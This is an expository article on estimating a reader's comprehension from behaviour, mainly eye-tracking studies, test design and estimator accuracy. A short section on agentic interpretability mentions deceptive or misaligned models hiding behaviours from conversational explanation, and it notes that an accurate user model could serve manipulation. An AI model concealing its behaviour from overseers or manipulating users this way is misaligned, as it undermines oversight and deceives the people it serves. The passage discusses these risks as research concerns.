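# Inferring a reader's understanding from behaviour without manipulating the reader

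## What counts as understanding, and how it is measured

Inferring a reader's understanding from behaviour means using what a person does while reading or conversing to estimate how much of a text or explanation they have taken in. Teachers do this when they watch faces and listen to questions. Software can attempt it using gaze, reading time, scrolling, quiz answers and follow-up questions, and can then adapt the explanation to the person. The research comes from the psychology of reading, educational technology and, more recently, AI interpretability, which tries to make the workings of AI models intelligible to people. Understanding, or comprehension, is best defined narrowly as what a test shows a reader can recall, infer or do correctly because of a text or explanation, which excludes a mere feeling of having understood.

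Suppose a bank employee reads a three-paragraph explanation of why a credit-scoring model rejected a loan application. The applicant earned enough but was rejected because of two missed payments. The employee also reads that missed payments count for more when an applicant's credit history is short. The employee spends forty seconds on the second paragraph, scrolls back to it once and types a question about income.

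Software that adapts the explanation to this employee has four parts. The signal is the record of behaviour (the forty seconds, the scroll back and the question). An estimator turns the signal into a score or a probability, such as a 0.4 chance that the employee has understood why the short history matters. A rule for responding sets the action for each estimate, such as adding a worked example whenever it falls below 0.5. The objective is the quantity the designers want the rule to raise.

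A designer can change the rule's objective while leaving almost everything else the same. The rule might be designed to raise the employee's score on a test the next morning, or the employee's rating of the explanation, which is a measure of engagement (how much people use, continue with or approve of a system). It might also be designed to raise the share of employees who pass on the model's refusals without objecting, in which case it could become a tool of manipulation (roughly, influence that bypasses or exploits a person's reasoning). The estimator can be accurate under any of these objectives, so showing that software can infer comprehension from behaviour does not show that it informs anyone.

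The choice of test affects both the estimator, which engineers train to predict a test result (its reference measure), and any teaching system that has a test result as its objective. If the test rewards shallow recall, the estimator will learn to detect shallow recall and the teaching system will learn to produce it.

### Agentic interpretability

Kim, Hewitt and colleagues at Google DeepMind make the most explicit argument for building such systems into AI models in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025). They propose that large language models (LLMs) should explain themselves in conversation, as a teacher would. They define agentic interpretability as a method that proactively helps a person understand over several turns of dialogue by developing and using a mental model of that person, which in turn lets the person form a better mental model of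 the LLM. They contrast it with "inspective" interpretability, in which researchers study the model's internal components.

In cognitive science, a mental model is an internal representation of something external that one uses to reason about it. When a user and an LLM model each other, the LLM's model can be implicit, as when an earlier remark that the user knows nothing about gravitational waves shapes later answers. It can also be explicit, such as a stored graph of what the user has grasped and where they are confused. Both are user models, a term that covers anything a system stores or computes about the person it serves.

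The paper argues that a system with no information about its user must guess what to explain, and will succeed only through luck or by saying a great deal. This may work for simple ideas but is inefficient for hard ones. A tutor who can identify tasks just beyond what a learner can do alone (Vygotsky's "zone of proximal development") can take the learner further. The paper cites earlier work in which chess grandmasters learned concepts from the AlphaZero program, and describes a hypothetical conversational successor that sets puzzles to fit each player's gaps. It also argues that people need to keep pace with increasingly capable models, whether or not this helps with the task at hand. These arguments rest on analogies with classrooms and human teams. The paper reports no experiments, so it doesn't compare tailored explanations with a good explanation that is the same for everyone.

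Kim and colleagues concede that conversation is a poor way to get a complete account of a model and may miss exactly the behaviours that a deceptive or misaligned model would hide, so they recommend inspective methods for high-stakes safety work. They also note that a model's picture of its user can alter its behaviour in subtle and unwanted ways, and that LLMs often have little insight into why they do well or badly, much as a native speaker can speak fluently without being able to state the grammar. Their partial answer to deception is to question the model while researchers manipulate its internals, so that the model has to maintain any false story against contradictory evidence. Otherwise the proposal relies on the model's cooperation. They judged in 2025 that most advanced models did not consistently show severe, overt deception, and saw this as a window for developing the method. A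 more serious worry than incompleteness is that an accurate user model is as useful for misleading a person as for teaching one.

Since nobody can inspect mental models directly, Kim and colleagues suggest testing whether the person can predict the AI model's behaviour. Let *x* be an input to the model and *y* its output. A concept function *f* assigns the pair a property *c* = *f*(*x*, *y*), such as whether the model would refuse the request or would rate the answer as good. The person talks with the model, then sees new inputs (and sometimes the outputs) and gives a prediction *ĉ* for each. The score is the share of cases in which *ĉ* equals *c*. For example, someone who has learned from the model that it favours flowery prose should be able to tell which of two new answers it would prefer. Where nobody can query *f*, as with some chess concepts, the fallback is to measure an end result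 such as the player's rating.

In a prediction test, the bank employee would look at new applications and say which ones the model will refuse. The large advantage over a quiz on the explanation is that this test compares the reader's belief with the model's behaviour, so believing a false explanation should lower the score. On a quiz, a reader who understood the false explanation could get full marks. However, someone may predict well from a rule of thumb without understanding any mechanism, and if the model refuses four applications in five, answering "refuse" every time scores 80%.

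The test is also hard to run on conversations. The person's replies are part of the method, which Kim and colleagues call "human-entangled-in-the-loop", so no two sessions are alike and controlled comparison is difficult. They recommend using LLMs in place of human learners during development, then doing the final check with real people.

### Three levels of comprehension, and the tests that reach them

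Psychologists of reading commonly distinguish three levels at which a reader represents a text (Southwell, Mills and colleagues, *Gaze-based predictive models of deep reading comprehension*). The surface code is a literal record of the words. The textbase is the meaning of the sentences, apart from their exact wording. The situation model combines information from several sentences or whole paragraphs with what the reader already knew.

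The bank employee who can repeat the phrase about short credit histories has the surface code. One who can say in other words that missed payments hurt newer borrowers more has the textbase. An employee with a situation model could work out that the same two missed payments might not have disqualified an applicant with a fifteen-year credit history, although the explanation never mentions such a person. People usually mean this last level when they say that someone has understood. It depends on the earlier levels, since a reader whose mind wanders past the key sentence has nothing to infer from.

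Tests differ in which level they reach.

| Test | What the person does | What it mainly reaches | Chief weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | Picks one of several answers | Textbase for stated facts; situation model if the question demands an inference | Prior knowledge and guessing help |
| Recall | Reproduces the content from memory | Surface code and textbase | People can repeat what they cannot apply |
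| Self-explanation | Explains the passage in response to an open prompt | Situation model | Someone must score it, and the exercise itself teaches |
| Concept inventory | Answers multiple-choice items whose wrong options express common misconceptions | Situation model of a whole topic | Needs a topic with well-catalogued misconceptions |
| Prediction of model behaviour | Foretells what an AI model will do with new inputs | A working model of the machine | Common outcomes are easy to guess |
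| Delayed test | Takes any of these after days or weeks | What has lasted | Forgetting and later reading blur the result |

Southwell and colleagues chose self-explanations as the reference measure for their gaze models. They argue that multiple choice gives only a pass or a fail on each item and may be biased towards what the reader already knew. An open answer shows the reader's inferences and links to earlier knowledge, and human raters can score it on a continuous scale. But self-explanation is also a reading strategy that has helped struggling readers, so a system that keeps asking for explanations improves the understanding it is meant to measure. This is useful in a classroom, but it makes it hard to tell in an experiment whether the tailoring or the questions helped.

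The timing of questions involves a similar trade-off. Unrelated interruptions during reading can disrupt comprehension, while questions about the text can improve it by showing readers what they haven't understood. A test at the end avoids both effects but measures memory along with comprehension. Southwell and colleagues collected self-explanations during and after reading, and also asked multiple-choice questions on inferences, some straight after reading and some a week later. Systems that give readers only a brief sense of clarity do worse on a delayed test. Readers forget exact wording quickly but retain a situation model for longer, so a reader who still answers correctly after a week has probably built one.

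### What a wrong answer can contain

A multiple-choice answer can show more than whether the reader was right. *STARC* (Berzak, Malmaud and Levy, 2020) gives each wrong option a fixed relation to the text. Answer A is correct and depends on a marked stretch of the passage, the critical span, which it usually paraphrases. B expresses a plausible misunderstanding of that span. C draws on another part of the passage, the distractor span. D sounds plausible but has no support in the text. The answers are ordered by the degree of comprehension they reflect, from A, which shows comprehension, to D, which shows no evidence of it.

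One of their passages describes Bolivia's exemption from the 1961 convention on narcotic drugs, which lets its indigenous people chew coca leaves. The question asks what the convention was for. A reader who picks A knows that it regulates international drugs policy. Option B is that the convention discusses whether indigenous Bolivians may chew coca, and a reader who picks it has found the right sentences but mistaken the exemption for the convention's purpose. Option C concerns the legal status of Bolivia's constitution, which is mentioned elsewhere in the paragraph. Option D, extradition agreements for traffickers, is an answer that a reader could think of knowing only that the text was about drugs.

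*Fine-Grained Prediction of Reading Comprehension from Eye Movements* (Shubi, Meiri and colleagues, 2024) reports how often readers chose each type of answer. In the study, 360 adult native speakers of English read newspaper paragraphs and answered one question after each without being able to look back. Among the 180 who read without seeing the question first, 81.2% of answers were A (correct), 10.3% B, 5.8% C and 2.7% D. About 55% of the wrong answers were therefore type B, compared with a third if they had been spread evenly. The other 180 saw the question before the paragraph and answered correctly 86.9% of the time, which suggests that a comprehension score depends partly on what the reader was looking for.

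A tailoring system can use this distinction to decide how to respond. It should explain the critical sentences more clearly after a B-type error, direct the reader to the right place after a C-type error, and perhaps start again after a D-type error. But one answer is weak evidence, because some readers who choose B may have just found it the most tempting option. Berzak and colleagues tested for this kind of bias by having RoBERTa, a language model, answer without the passage, and it chose the three wrong options about equally often. But they also found that people and machines guess in fundamentally different ways, so the test doesn't show which option an inattentive person would pick. That finding is also a reason not to rely heavily on simulated learners.

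Without the passage, RoBERTa answered 37.2% of the questions correctly, compared with the 25% expected from guessing among four options. On RACE, a widely used older question set, it answered 47.1% correctly. A correct answer is therefore weaker evidence of understanding than it looks, since the definition requires that the reader can answer *because of* the text. Flawed questions also limit the measure. Three human judges unanimously found that 18.3% of RACE questions lacked a single correct answer, compared with 3.4% for the STARC set. That error rate makes RACE an unsuitable reference measure for an estimator to predict.

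### Why asking the reader is not enough

This testing would be unnecessary if people could say whether they had understood. Psychologists call this ability metacomprehension. In the usual experiment, participants read several texts, judge how well they understood each, and then take a test on each. The researcher correlates each participant's judgements with that participant's scores. A correlation of 1 means the judgements ranked the texts in the same order as the scores, and 0 means they gave no information about that order.

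Prinz, Golke and Wittwer (2020), in *How accurately can learners discriminate their comprehension of texts?*, pooled 145 independent subgroups from 94 studies and found an average correlation of 0.24 (95% confidence interval 0.21 to 0.26). The narrow interval makes it unlikely that a few unusual samples produced the low figure, though accuracy varied with the readers' education, when they made the judgement and the format of the questions. Dunlosky and Lipko had already called accuracy "quite poor" in their 2007 review *Metacomprehension*. They also argued that the standard method may itself lower accuracy, so 0.24 describes how people do under the usual procedure and may not be the best they can do.

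Many of these studies use the Goodman–Kruskal gamma correlation, which compares pairs of texts on which a reader's judgements and test scores both differ. Gamma is the number of pairs the reader judged in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the total, so the share in the right order is (1 + gamma)/2. *Teachers' monitoring of students' text comprehension* cites a gamma of .27 for adults, which means that they order about 64 pairs in 100 correctly, compared with 50 by guessing.

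This is relative accuracy, which *Cross-linguistic effects of pre-reading prediction, cue encoding, and retrieval interval* distinguishes from absolute accuracy, the match between the judged level and the actual one. A reader might perfectly rank five texts by how well they understood them and still overestimate their understanding of all five. A user's judgments need relative accuracy if a system uses them to choose which paragraph to explain again, and absolute accuracy if it uses them to decide whether to stop explaining.

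Certain prompts make readers much better at judging their own comprehension. *Teachers' monitoring of students' text comprehension* summarises research in which adults' gamma rose to about .70, or 85 pairs in 100 ranked correctly, when they first listed keywords for each text some time after reading it. Sixth-graders reached about .40, where other studies of children without prompts had found zero or less. The delay matters because readers' memory of the wording has faded by then, so they have to rely on their situation model. Hoffmann's (2021) interview with Prinz in *Self-regulated learning* describes a simpler remedy, telling readers in advance that the test will ask for deeper understanding rather than isolated facts. Prinz found this the most effective of the measures she and her colleagues compared. Still, a system that has collected keywords from its user could score them directly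 instead of asking the user to judge their own understanding.

Trusting only the self-reports of good learners would not help much. *Good Learners Are Poor Monitors*, a meta-analysis with 2,406 participants, found that people who learned better monitored their learning slightly less accurately, partly because they remembered items they had expected to forget. Those were judgements about learning in general, so the result may not fully apply to texts.

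People tend to overestimate how well they understand the way things work, which Rozenblit and Keil (2002) called the illusion of explanatory depth. Gaviria and Corredor (2024) describe the experiment in *Understanding, fast and shallow*. Participants first learned to use a 7-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, then rated how well they understood the workings of 48 things, including a zipper and a can opener. They wrote step-by-step causal explanations for four of them, answered a question that required knowledge of the mechanism, read an expert's explanation, and rated themselves again. Ratings fell once people had tried to explain, and the fall was larger for causal mechanisms than for film plots, facts such as national capitals, or procedures such as cooking pasta. Other researchers later calculated an effect size of *d* = 0.49 from two of the original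 studies, a drop of about half a standard deviation.

The usual explanation is that people mistake a general sense of how something works for knowledge of its parts. Mills and Keil (2004), in *Knowing the limits of one's understanding*, write that adults recognise the illusion by trying to explain. But Meyers and colleagues (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, found that explaining an unrelated phenomenon also exposed the illusion, so part of the drop may be a general loss of confidence rather than the discovery of a particular gap. The cause of the illusion is also unsettled. Gaviria and Corredor tested 255 students on events in their country's history and expected a larger illusion for topics that people feel they ought to know, especially under mental load. Neither factor had a direct effect. Students who did worse on the memory task showed a larger illusion, but only in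 exploratory analyses.

These experiments compare people's ratings with their own later ratings, and they concern things people have lived with for years. Someone who has just read an explanation is in a different position. *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding* nevertheless holds that people are especially likely to overrate their understanding when something is explained to them, and the essay *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* expects easy access to answers from search engines and AI to make the problem worse. It is plausible that readers overrate their understanding in the same way, but the metacomprehension studies, in which people judge texts they have just read, support this more directly.

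The question "did you understand?" is also vague. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* points out that someone who asks how a Bluetooth speaker works normally wants to pair a phone with it, not to learn about short-range radio. The bank employee who answers "yes" may mean only that he knows which letter to send to the applicant.

### Measuring gaze, and scoring an estimator

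Much of the evidence on reading comes from eye trackers and is described in terms of fixations, saccades and regressions. A fixation is a pause of the eyes on one spot, such as when the employee's eyes rest on "missed", and typically lasts around 225 milliseconds. A saccade is the jump to the next pause, such as from "missed" to "payments", and covers about eight characters in ordinary reading. A regression is a saccade back to text already read, such as from "short history" at the end of the sentence to "missed". Southwell and colleagues put regressions at 10 to 25% of saccades. Readers fixate only about two thirds of the words, so a skipped word is not a sign of inattention.

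Plain accuracy is a misleading measure of an estimator when most answers are correct. In the data of Shubi and colleagues, 81.2% of answers in ordinary reading were correct, so an estimator that always predicts "understood" would be right 81.2% of the time without detecting any failure to understand. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the estimator's success rates on correct and wrong answers. An estimator that always predicts "understood" gets 100% of the correct answers and none of the wrong ones, so its balanced accuracy is 50%, the same as guessing between two classes. One that recognised 70% of correct answers and 60% of wrong ones would score 65%, even though its plain accuracy would be lower, at about 68%.

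The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that an estimator gives a randomly chosen reader who understood a higher score than a randomly chosen reader who did not, with ties counting as half. It doesn't require a cut-off score for deciding who understood. Suppose two readers who understood receive 0.9 and 0.6, and two who did not receive 0.7 and 0.2. The estimator ranks three of the four possible pairs correctly, all except 0.6 and 0.7, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.0.

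A predictor can reach a good AUROC without any information about individual readers. For example, a quiz might have an easy question that 95 of 100 people answer correctly and a hard one that 60 of 100 do. A predictor that gives every answer to the easy question one high score, and every answer to the hard question one lower score, reaches an AUROC of 0.75. To show that gaze or scrolling reveals comprehension, researchers must therefore beat a text-only baseline, a predictor that uses only the passage and the question.

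## Estimating comprehension from eye movements

Gaze gives a far more detailed record of reading than scrolling or page times. *LEXIC* (Lee, Go and colleagues, 2026) reports that an adult makes around 113 fixations while reading a newspaper paragraph of about 110 words. A good eye tracker records where each fixation fell and how long it lasted. For a single question about a single paragraph, the best current models that use this record beat a text-only baseline by a small margin.

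### The eye–mind link and its limits

Researchers call the assumed coupling between gaze and thought the eye–mind link. Southwell and colleagues review the evidence for it. Readers spend less time on common words and on words they can predict from the context. A surprising word at the end of a sentence draws more and longer fixations, and regressions to earlier parts of the sentence. Difficulty can also spill over, lengthening the fixation after a hard word. Harder passages produce more fixations, and longer ones on average.

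The E-Z Reader model explains these effects by assuming that people attend to one word at a time. How quickly they retrieve a word's meaning affects when their eyes move on, and failing to fit the word into the sentence can trigger a regression. This is why the bank employee who expects to read about income but finds "short history" might jump back to "missed payments". In a rival model, SWIFT, readers can process several words at once, but their eye movements also depend on word recognition.

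Word recognition is several steps away from understanding an explanation. Southwell and colleagues note that no accepted theory connects eye movements with how readers build a situation model. They estimate comprehension indirectly, by using gaze to detect when a reader hasn't taken in a key sentence and predicting that the reader's later inferences will fail.

Readers often repair their understanding without leaving any trace in their eye movements. They can resolve a contradiction in a text without looking back at it, and Caruso, Peacock and colleagues (2022), in *Going Deep and Far*, point out that people can reprocess a remembered phrase within milliseconds without moving their eyes. Southwell and colleagues conclude that this puts an upper limit on how accurately anyone can infer comprehension from gaze, which larger datasets and better models won't remove.

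The same eye movement can also have opposite causes. A long fixation may mean that the reader is working on a difficult word or has stopped thinking about the text. Caruso, Moulder and colleagues (2026) argue in *Exploring Temporal Dynamics Underlying Eye Gaze, EEG, and Text Characteristics* that these cannot be distinguished from gaze alone, so they also record brain activity. Mind-wandering often goes with fewer and longer fixations, but some studies find no change in the number of fixations, or an increase.

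Regressions are just as ambiguous. *Using Eye Movements From a "Read-Only" Task to Predict Text Comprehension* (Mézière, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a study of 50 adults in which those who made more regressions tended to understand more. Another study it describes, with three larger datasets, found no significant association. A regression suggests that the reader noticed a problem and perhaps solved it. Someone who has misunderstood the sentence about short credit histories without noticing may read straight on.

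### From the camera to a prediction

Recording begins with calibration. The person looks at dots in known positions while a camera films the eye, and software works out how the image of the eye maps to a point on the screen. Berzak, Malmaud and colleagues (2025) describe in *OneStop* how they recorded the 360 newspaper readers whose answers Shubi and colleagues analysed. Their tracker measured the position of one eye 1,000 times a second. Participants sat in a soundproofed room, tried to keep their heads still, and wore contact lenses if they normally needed glasses. Each paragraph appeared only after they had looked steadily at a target where its first letter would be.

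Software then sorts the samples into fixations and saccades, usually by speed. Caruso, Peacock and colleagues used an acceleration threshold and a speed threshold of 30 degrees of visual angle per second, which is 0.03 degrees between samples at 1,000 samples a second. They discarded fixations shorter than 40 milliseconds or longer than three seconds as probable errors. They also dropped the first and last fixation on each page because people were probably just finding their place.

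The software aligns fixations with words by drawing a box around each word and assigning it every fixation inside the box. A small calibration error can put a fixation on the neighbouring word or the line below. Researchers can correct such errors by hand, but this takes too long for a live system. Caruso, Peacock and colleagues left them uncorrected for this reason, and in a pilot comparison the correction made little difference to their predictions.

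The next step turns fixations into features, the numbers that the estimator receives. Suppose the bank employee fixates "history" for 210 milliseconds and then again for 180, jumps back to "missed" for 250, returns to "history" for 190 and reads on. The standard measures for "history" are as follows.

| Measure | What it includes | Value |
|---|---|---|
| First-fixation duration | The first fixation on the word | 210 ms |
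| Gaze duration | All fixations on the word before the eyes first leave it | 390 ms |
| Total reading time | All fixations on the word, including later returns | 580 ms |
| Go-past time | Everything from first reaching the word until the eyes move beyond it, including time on earlier words | 830 ms |

Mézière and colleagues call first-fixation duration and gaze duration early measures because they mostly reflect word recognition. Total reading time and go-past time are late measures, which also reflect how the reader processes the sentence and the wider text. The employee's go-past time on "history" is more than twice the gaze duration because something about the word made the employee look back at earlier text.

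Other features summarise a whole page. Southwell and colleagues used seven, including the number of fixations per word, their average duration, the share of regressions and the reading time per word. When they added 76 more, their main model, a linear regression, made clearly worse predictions. With data from little more than a hundred readers, a model given that many features can easily fit chance patterns in the training data.

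Gaze features are hard to interpret without the properties of the words. A fixation of 300 milliseconds is more unusual on "loan" than on "creditworthiness". Models therefore often receive each word's length and frequency, and sometimes its surprisal, which measures how unexpected the word is in its context. Surprisal is −log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability a language model assigns to the word given the preceding text. A word with a probability of 1 in 2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1 in 1,024 has 10 bits.

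Word frequency and length may be enough in practice, without surprisal. When Lee and colleagues added surprisal to a model that already had both, its AUROC rose by 0.006 for unseen readers and fell by 0.002 for unseen texts, and neither change was statistically significant. Omitting surprisal would save computation, because a system can look up frequency and length in a table but needs a language model to compute surprisal.

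Engineers then adjust the model's parameters until its predictions match the test results in the training data as closely as possible. Shubi and colleagues trained their model on equal numbers of trials with each type of answer, so that it couldn't do well just by predicting that everyone had understood.

The division between training and test data affects the result as much as the choice of model. Shubi and colleagues used about 64% of the trials for training, 17% for choosing settings and 19% for testing. They kept each article's paragraphs together because they share subject matter, and they ran three tests. The first used unseen readers, as when a new bank employee reads a standard explanation that many colleagues have read. The second used unseen texts, as when an employee the estimator already has data on reads something new. In the third, both were unseen, so the estimator had no data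 on how the person reads or which parts of the text people tend to get wrong. If an AI model writes a fresh explanation in each conversation, the text is always unseen, and with a new user the third and hardest condition applies.

### A model that joins gaze and text

Shubi and colleagues' MAG-QEye is a good example of combining gaze with language. It starts from RoBERTa, the language model that Berzak and colleagues had used to test their questions. RoBERTa represents each word as a long list of numbers and revises the list in a series of layers, so that the list for "history", for example, comes to reflect the words around it. MAG-QEye changes these lists according to how the reader looked at each word.

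Let *Z*ᵢ be the representation of word *i* at a chosen layer, and let *E*ᵢ be the word's gaze measures together with its properties, such as length and frequency. The model converts *E*ᵢ into a list *H*ᵢ of the same length as *Z*ᵢ, then replaces *Z*ᵢ with

*Z*ᵢ + α*H*ᵢ

where α controls the size of the shift. The remaining layers process the shifted representations along with the question. A small classifier at the end then predicts whether this reader will answer correctly.

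Training determines what the shifts do. They can emphasise some words and play down others, so the model could in principle learn that a reader who skipped the words a question depends on is likely to answer it incorrectly. A second model from the same paper, RoBERTa-QEye, leaves the word representations unchanged and adds the gaze data as extra items in the input. Both models can relate the question to where the reader looked, unlike a model based only on average fixation times.

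### Accuracy on a single question

Most earlier studies predicted a reader's total score over several questions, and some reduced this to "high" or "low". Shubi and colleagues introduced the task of predicting one person's answer to one question from their gaze over one paragraph. This task better suits a tailoring system, which has to know which paragraph to explain again. OneStop made the task possible with 486 questions and 19,440 answers, whereas the only comparable public dataset, SB-SAT, has 20 questions and 95 readers.

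The best model in ordinary reading was MAG-QEye, with a balanced accuracy of 59.2%. RoBERTa, given only the paragraph and the question, reached 58.7%. The difference was not statistically significant, and the comparison favours gaze because it sets the best of eight gaze models against a single baseline. Models that used gaze without text did worse. A logistic regression on average gaze measures reached 52.2%, and a neural network trained on the sequence of fixations reached 51.1%.

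With unseen readers but familiar texts, the text-only model reached 63.1% because it had learned from other people's answers which questions were hard. MAG-QEye reached 64.1%, a small but significant gain. That is about 14 points above guessing, but gaze contributed only one of those points. With unseen texts, the text-only model fell to 54.8%, and the best gaze model reached only 55.5%.

Gaze helped more consistently when the task was to predict which of the four answers a reader would choose. On unseen texts in ordinary reading, the text-only model scored 25.3%, close to chance, while the four gaze models scored between 27.9% and 29.4%, all significantly higher. So gaze carries some information about how a person has understood a new text, but a tailoring system that used these predictions to tell a misreading from inattention would still be wrong about seven times in ten.

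More recent figures come from *EyeBench* (Shubi, Reich and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark, or shared set of data and tests for comparing models. *EyeBench* evaluates twelve gaze models on several public datasets. Three of the datasets measure comprehension, including PoTeC, which records German speakers. These are the AUROC values from *EyeBench*, pooled over tests with unseen readers, unseen texts or both.

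| Dataset | Readers | Reading speed only | Text only | Best model using gaze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OneStop | 180 | 0.496 | 0.611 | 0.629 |
| SB-SAT | 95 | 0.508 | 0.559 | 0.574 |
| PoTeC | 75 | 0.519 | 0.563 | 0.590 |

MAG-Eye, the benchmark's version of MAG-QEye, had the best result on OneStop. A different model came first on each dataset, so chance may have decided part of the ranking. However, MAG-Eye and one version of RoBERTa-QEye beat the text-only baseline on all three datasets, so gaze data probably does give a slight advantage. Reading speed, which can be measured without an eye tracker, was almost useless for predicting individual answers.

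Lee and colleagues tested a very small model, LEXIC, which has about 41,600 parameters, compared with 125 million for the smaller version of RoBERTa. It processes the sequence of fixations in both directions, using each one's position and duration, the pupil size, and the frequency and length of the fixated word. In the September 2026 revision of the paper, which first appeared in July, LEXIC has an AUROC of 0.529 on unseen texts and 0.554 on unseen readers. Guessing would score 0.5, and an older gaze-only network scored 0.496 in both tests.

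When both reader and text were unseen, LEXIC scored 0.520 and the older network 0.510, a difference well within chance (*p* = .770; 95% CI −0.043 to +0.062). That test has only about 97 readings in each round, compared with about 875 in the others, so a modest gain could easily go undetected. Pooled over all three tests, LEXIC scored 0.542, far below the 0.611 of EyeBench's text-only model. If a bank has already collected other employees' answers about its standard explanation, those answers would be a better guide to who will misunderstand it than LEXIC's analysis of each person's gaze.

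LEXIC's raw scores also needed correcting before anyone could treat them as probabilities. An estimator is well calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the readings it gives a 0.8 chance of success do succeed. Lee and colleagues rescaled the scores, which reduced the average gap between predicted and actual rates from about 0.27 to between 0.02 and 0.05. But a well-calibrated estimator can still be uninformative. One that gave every reader in OneStop a probability of 0.812 would be well calibrated but would not distinguish between them.

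### Why coarser predictions look better

Southwell and colleagues report a more encouraging result from students who read a 6,500-word extract from a book on surface tension. In one study 131 people wrote self-explanations after reading, and in another 106 people wrote them during reading. Predictions from gaze correlated with human raters' scores at .322 and .354, both for readers whose data was not used to train the model.

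They calculated these correlations after averaging each person's scores. The result therefore shows that gaze helps to tell which readers understood more of a long text, while the single-question task asks whether one reader understood one point. Averaging removes much of the luck in individual answers. If a gaze measure reflects a stable trait of the reader and correlates with a single answer at *r*, its correlation with the average of *n* answers is

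*r* × √(*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ))

where ρ is the share of the variation in single answers that comes from stable differences between readers. Take *n* = 12, roughly the number of self-explanations per person in the first study, and suppose that ρ is 0.1. The multiplier is then √(12/2.1), or about 2.4. A correlation of 0.14 with single answers, which would be of little use for choosing a paragraph to explain again, becomes 0.34 with the average. The values of *r* and ρ here are invented, but they show that the same weak signal can produce both kinds of result.

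The reference measures differ too. Each self-explanation covered a section of about 430 words, while a OneStop question depends on only about 32. The question therefore misclassifies good readers who overlook one phrase and poor readers who guess well.

Gaze is also better at identifying lasting characteristics of people. On another EyeBench dataset, one model detected dyslexia with an AUROC of 0.834. Researchers also use gaze to estimate how well someone knows a language, as in *Language Proficiency Assessment from Eye Movements in Naturalistic Passage Reading* (2026). Part of the correlation that Southwell and colleagues found may come from differences in general reading skill.

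They tested for this by shuffling each person's scores among the sections of the text and fitting the model again. If the model had learned only who the good readers were, shuffling should not have lowered the correlation. Among the readers whose scores changed most in the shuffle, the correlation fell from .304 to .171 in the first study and from .313 to .189 in the second. This suggests that gaze also reflects how the same reader's comprehension differs between sections, though the evidence is indirect because these correlations still compare people's averages.

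The predictions held up over time. In the first study, they correlated at about .29 with scores on multiple-choice inference questions asked straight after reading, and at about .35 with scores on similar questions a week later. Caruso, Peacock and colleagues likewise predicted how 147 students answered both factual and inferential questions at least seven days after reading five texts. These delayed results are some evidence that gaze is related to more than shallow recall.

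A correlation of .35 accounts for only about 12% of the differences between readers. The two studies by Southwell and colleagues used the same extract, so they did not test the model on a new text. In the first study, the correlation was also not significant (.139) for participants who had watched a happy film clip beforehand. A teacher could use an estimator like this to decide which students to check on after a long chapter, but a system that rewrites individual paragraphs would need a finer-grained one.

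### How many warnings would be false

Even the single-question estimators do better than guessing, at 59%, but the value of a warning depends on how many readers fail, and in OneStop most succeed. Suppose an estimator flags readings in which it predicts that the person has not understood. Its sensitivity is the share of real failures it flags, and its specificity is the share of successes it leaves unflagged. Assume both are 59%, which gives a balanced accuracy close to that of the best model in 2024.

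| Of 1,000 readings | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader answered wrongly | 111 | 77 | 188 |
| Reader answered correctly | 333 | 479 | 812 |
| Total | 444 | 556 | 1,000 |

The estimator flags 444 readings, of which about 111 are real failures, so three in four warnings are false. It also misses 77 failures. Flagging 444 readings at random would catch about 83 failures, so using calibration, fixations and language models catches about 28 more. If the system adds a worked example after each warning, three quarters of those examples go to readers who had already understood.

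Sensitivity and specificity would both have to reach 81.2% for half of the warnings to be right at this failure rate. No model in these studies comes near that on single questions. A larger share of the warnings would be right if the explanation were harder. If half of 1,000 readers failed, the same 59% would produce 295 true warnings and 205 false ones. Gaze-based warnings are therefore least reliable where the explanation is already good. Shubi and colleagues consider their models far too inaccurate for use outside research, and warn that errors could disadvantage groups such as older people and non-native speakers.

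### Webcams, phones and glasses

All of these results come from dedicated eye trackers in laboratories. A tracker that samples 1,000 times a second measures a typical 225-millisecond fixation 225 times. A webcam that records 30 frames a second captures it in about seven frames, so it can only roughly determine when the fixation began and ended, and it may miss a short saccade.

Errors in measured gaze position are a further problem. In OneStop each letter was about a third of a degree wide, and Berzak and colleagues used triple spacing to separate the lines. With single spacing the lines would be about 0.7 degrees apart, and an error of half a degree could place a fixation on the wrong line. Word-level models such as MAG-QEye would then attribute the reader's hesitation to a word they hadn't been looking at.

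Page-level features probably work with cheaper equipment. Southwell and colleagues used a tracker that took 120 samples a second and let people move their heads and wear glasses. Even so, the two studies had usable gaze data for only 82% and 89% of pages on average, partly because some participants had barely looked at a page before moving on. OneStop's figures are also slightly optimistic, since its researchers excluded people who couldn't complete the experiment, most often because of tracking or calibration problems. A commercial product would have to serve those people too.

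Nobody has established how accurately a webcam, phone or pair of smart glasses can predict comprehension in the single-question task. Shubi and colleagues cite work that distinguished deep reading from skimming on smartphones, and work that detected reading with glasses that measure the electrical signals of eye movements. They say that comprehension prediction on such devices still needs testing, and detecting comprehension is much harder than detecting reading. EyeBench includes only datasets with at least 500 samples a second, which rules out ordinary webcams. Researchers could start with WebQAmGaze, a multilingual collection of webcam recordings listed in *Eye-Tracking-while-Reading* (2026), a survey of datasets.

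Estimating comprehension from eye movements no longer requires much computing power. LEXIC takes up 166 kilobytes and processes a paragraph in 1.4 milliseconds on one core of a laptop processor, compared with 122 milliseconds for a single pass through the smaller RoBERTa. It could run on a phone without sending the gaze data anywhere. But Lee and colleagues evaluated it only on recordings from research trackers, and it gives its estimate after the reader finishes the passage, too late to help with a sentence in the middle.

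### Reading without a test in view

Participants in these experiments usually know they will be asked questions, unlike a bank employee reading an explanation at work. People read differently when they have a task. *Decoding Reading Goals from Eye Movements* (2024) cites several studies in which people read faster on average when looking for particular information than when reading normally.

The task can also change how well gaze predicts comprehension. Mézière and colleagues describe a 2014 experiment in which 39 students read tutorial slides. A neural network predicted their answers with 79 to 89% accuracy when they could see the questions before or while reading, but with 49% accuracy when the questions came afterwards. The high figures are unreliable because the sample was small and the researchers did not test the network on new readers. Still, people who know the question plausibly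 look for the answer, and their gaze may show whether they found it. In OneStop, however, most models were slightly less accurate for readers who had seen the question first. In earlier work, Mézière and colleagues also found that the best set of gaze predictors was different for each of three standard comprehension tests.

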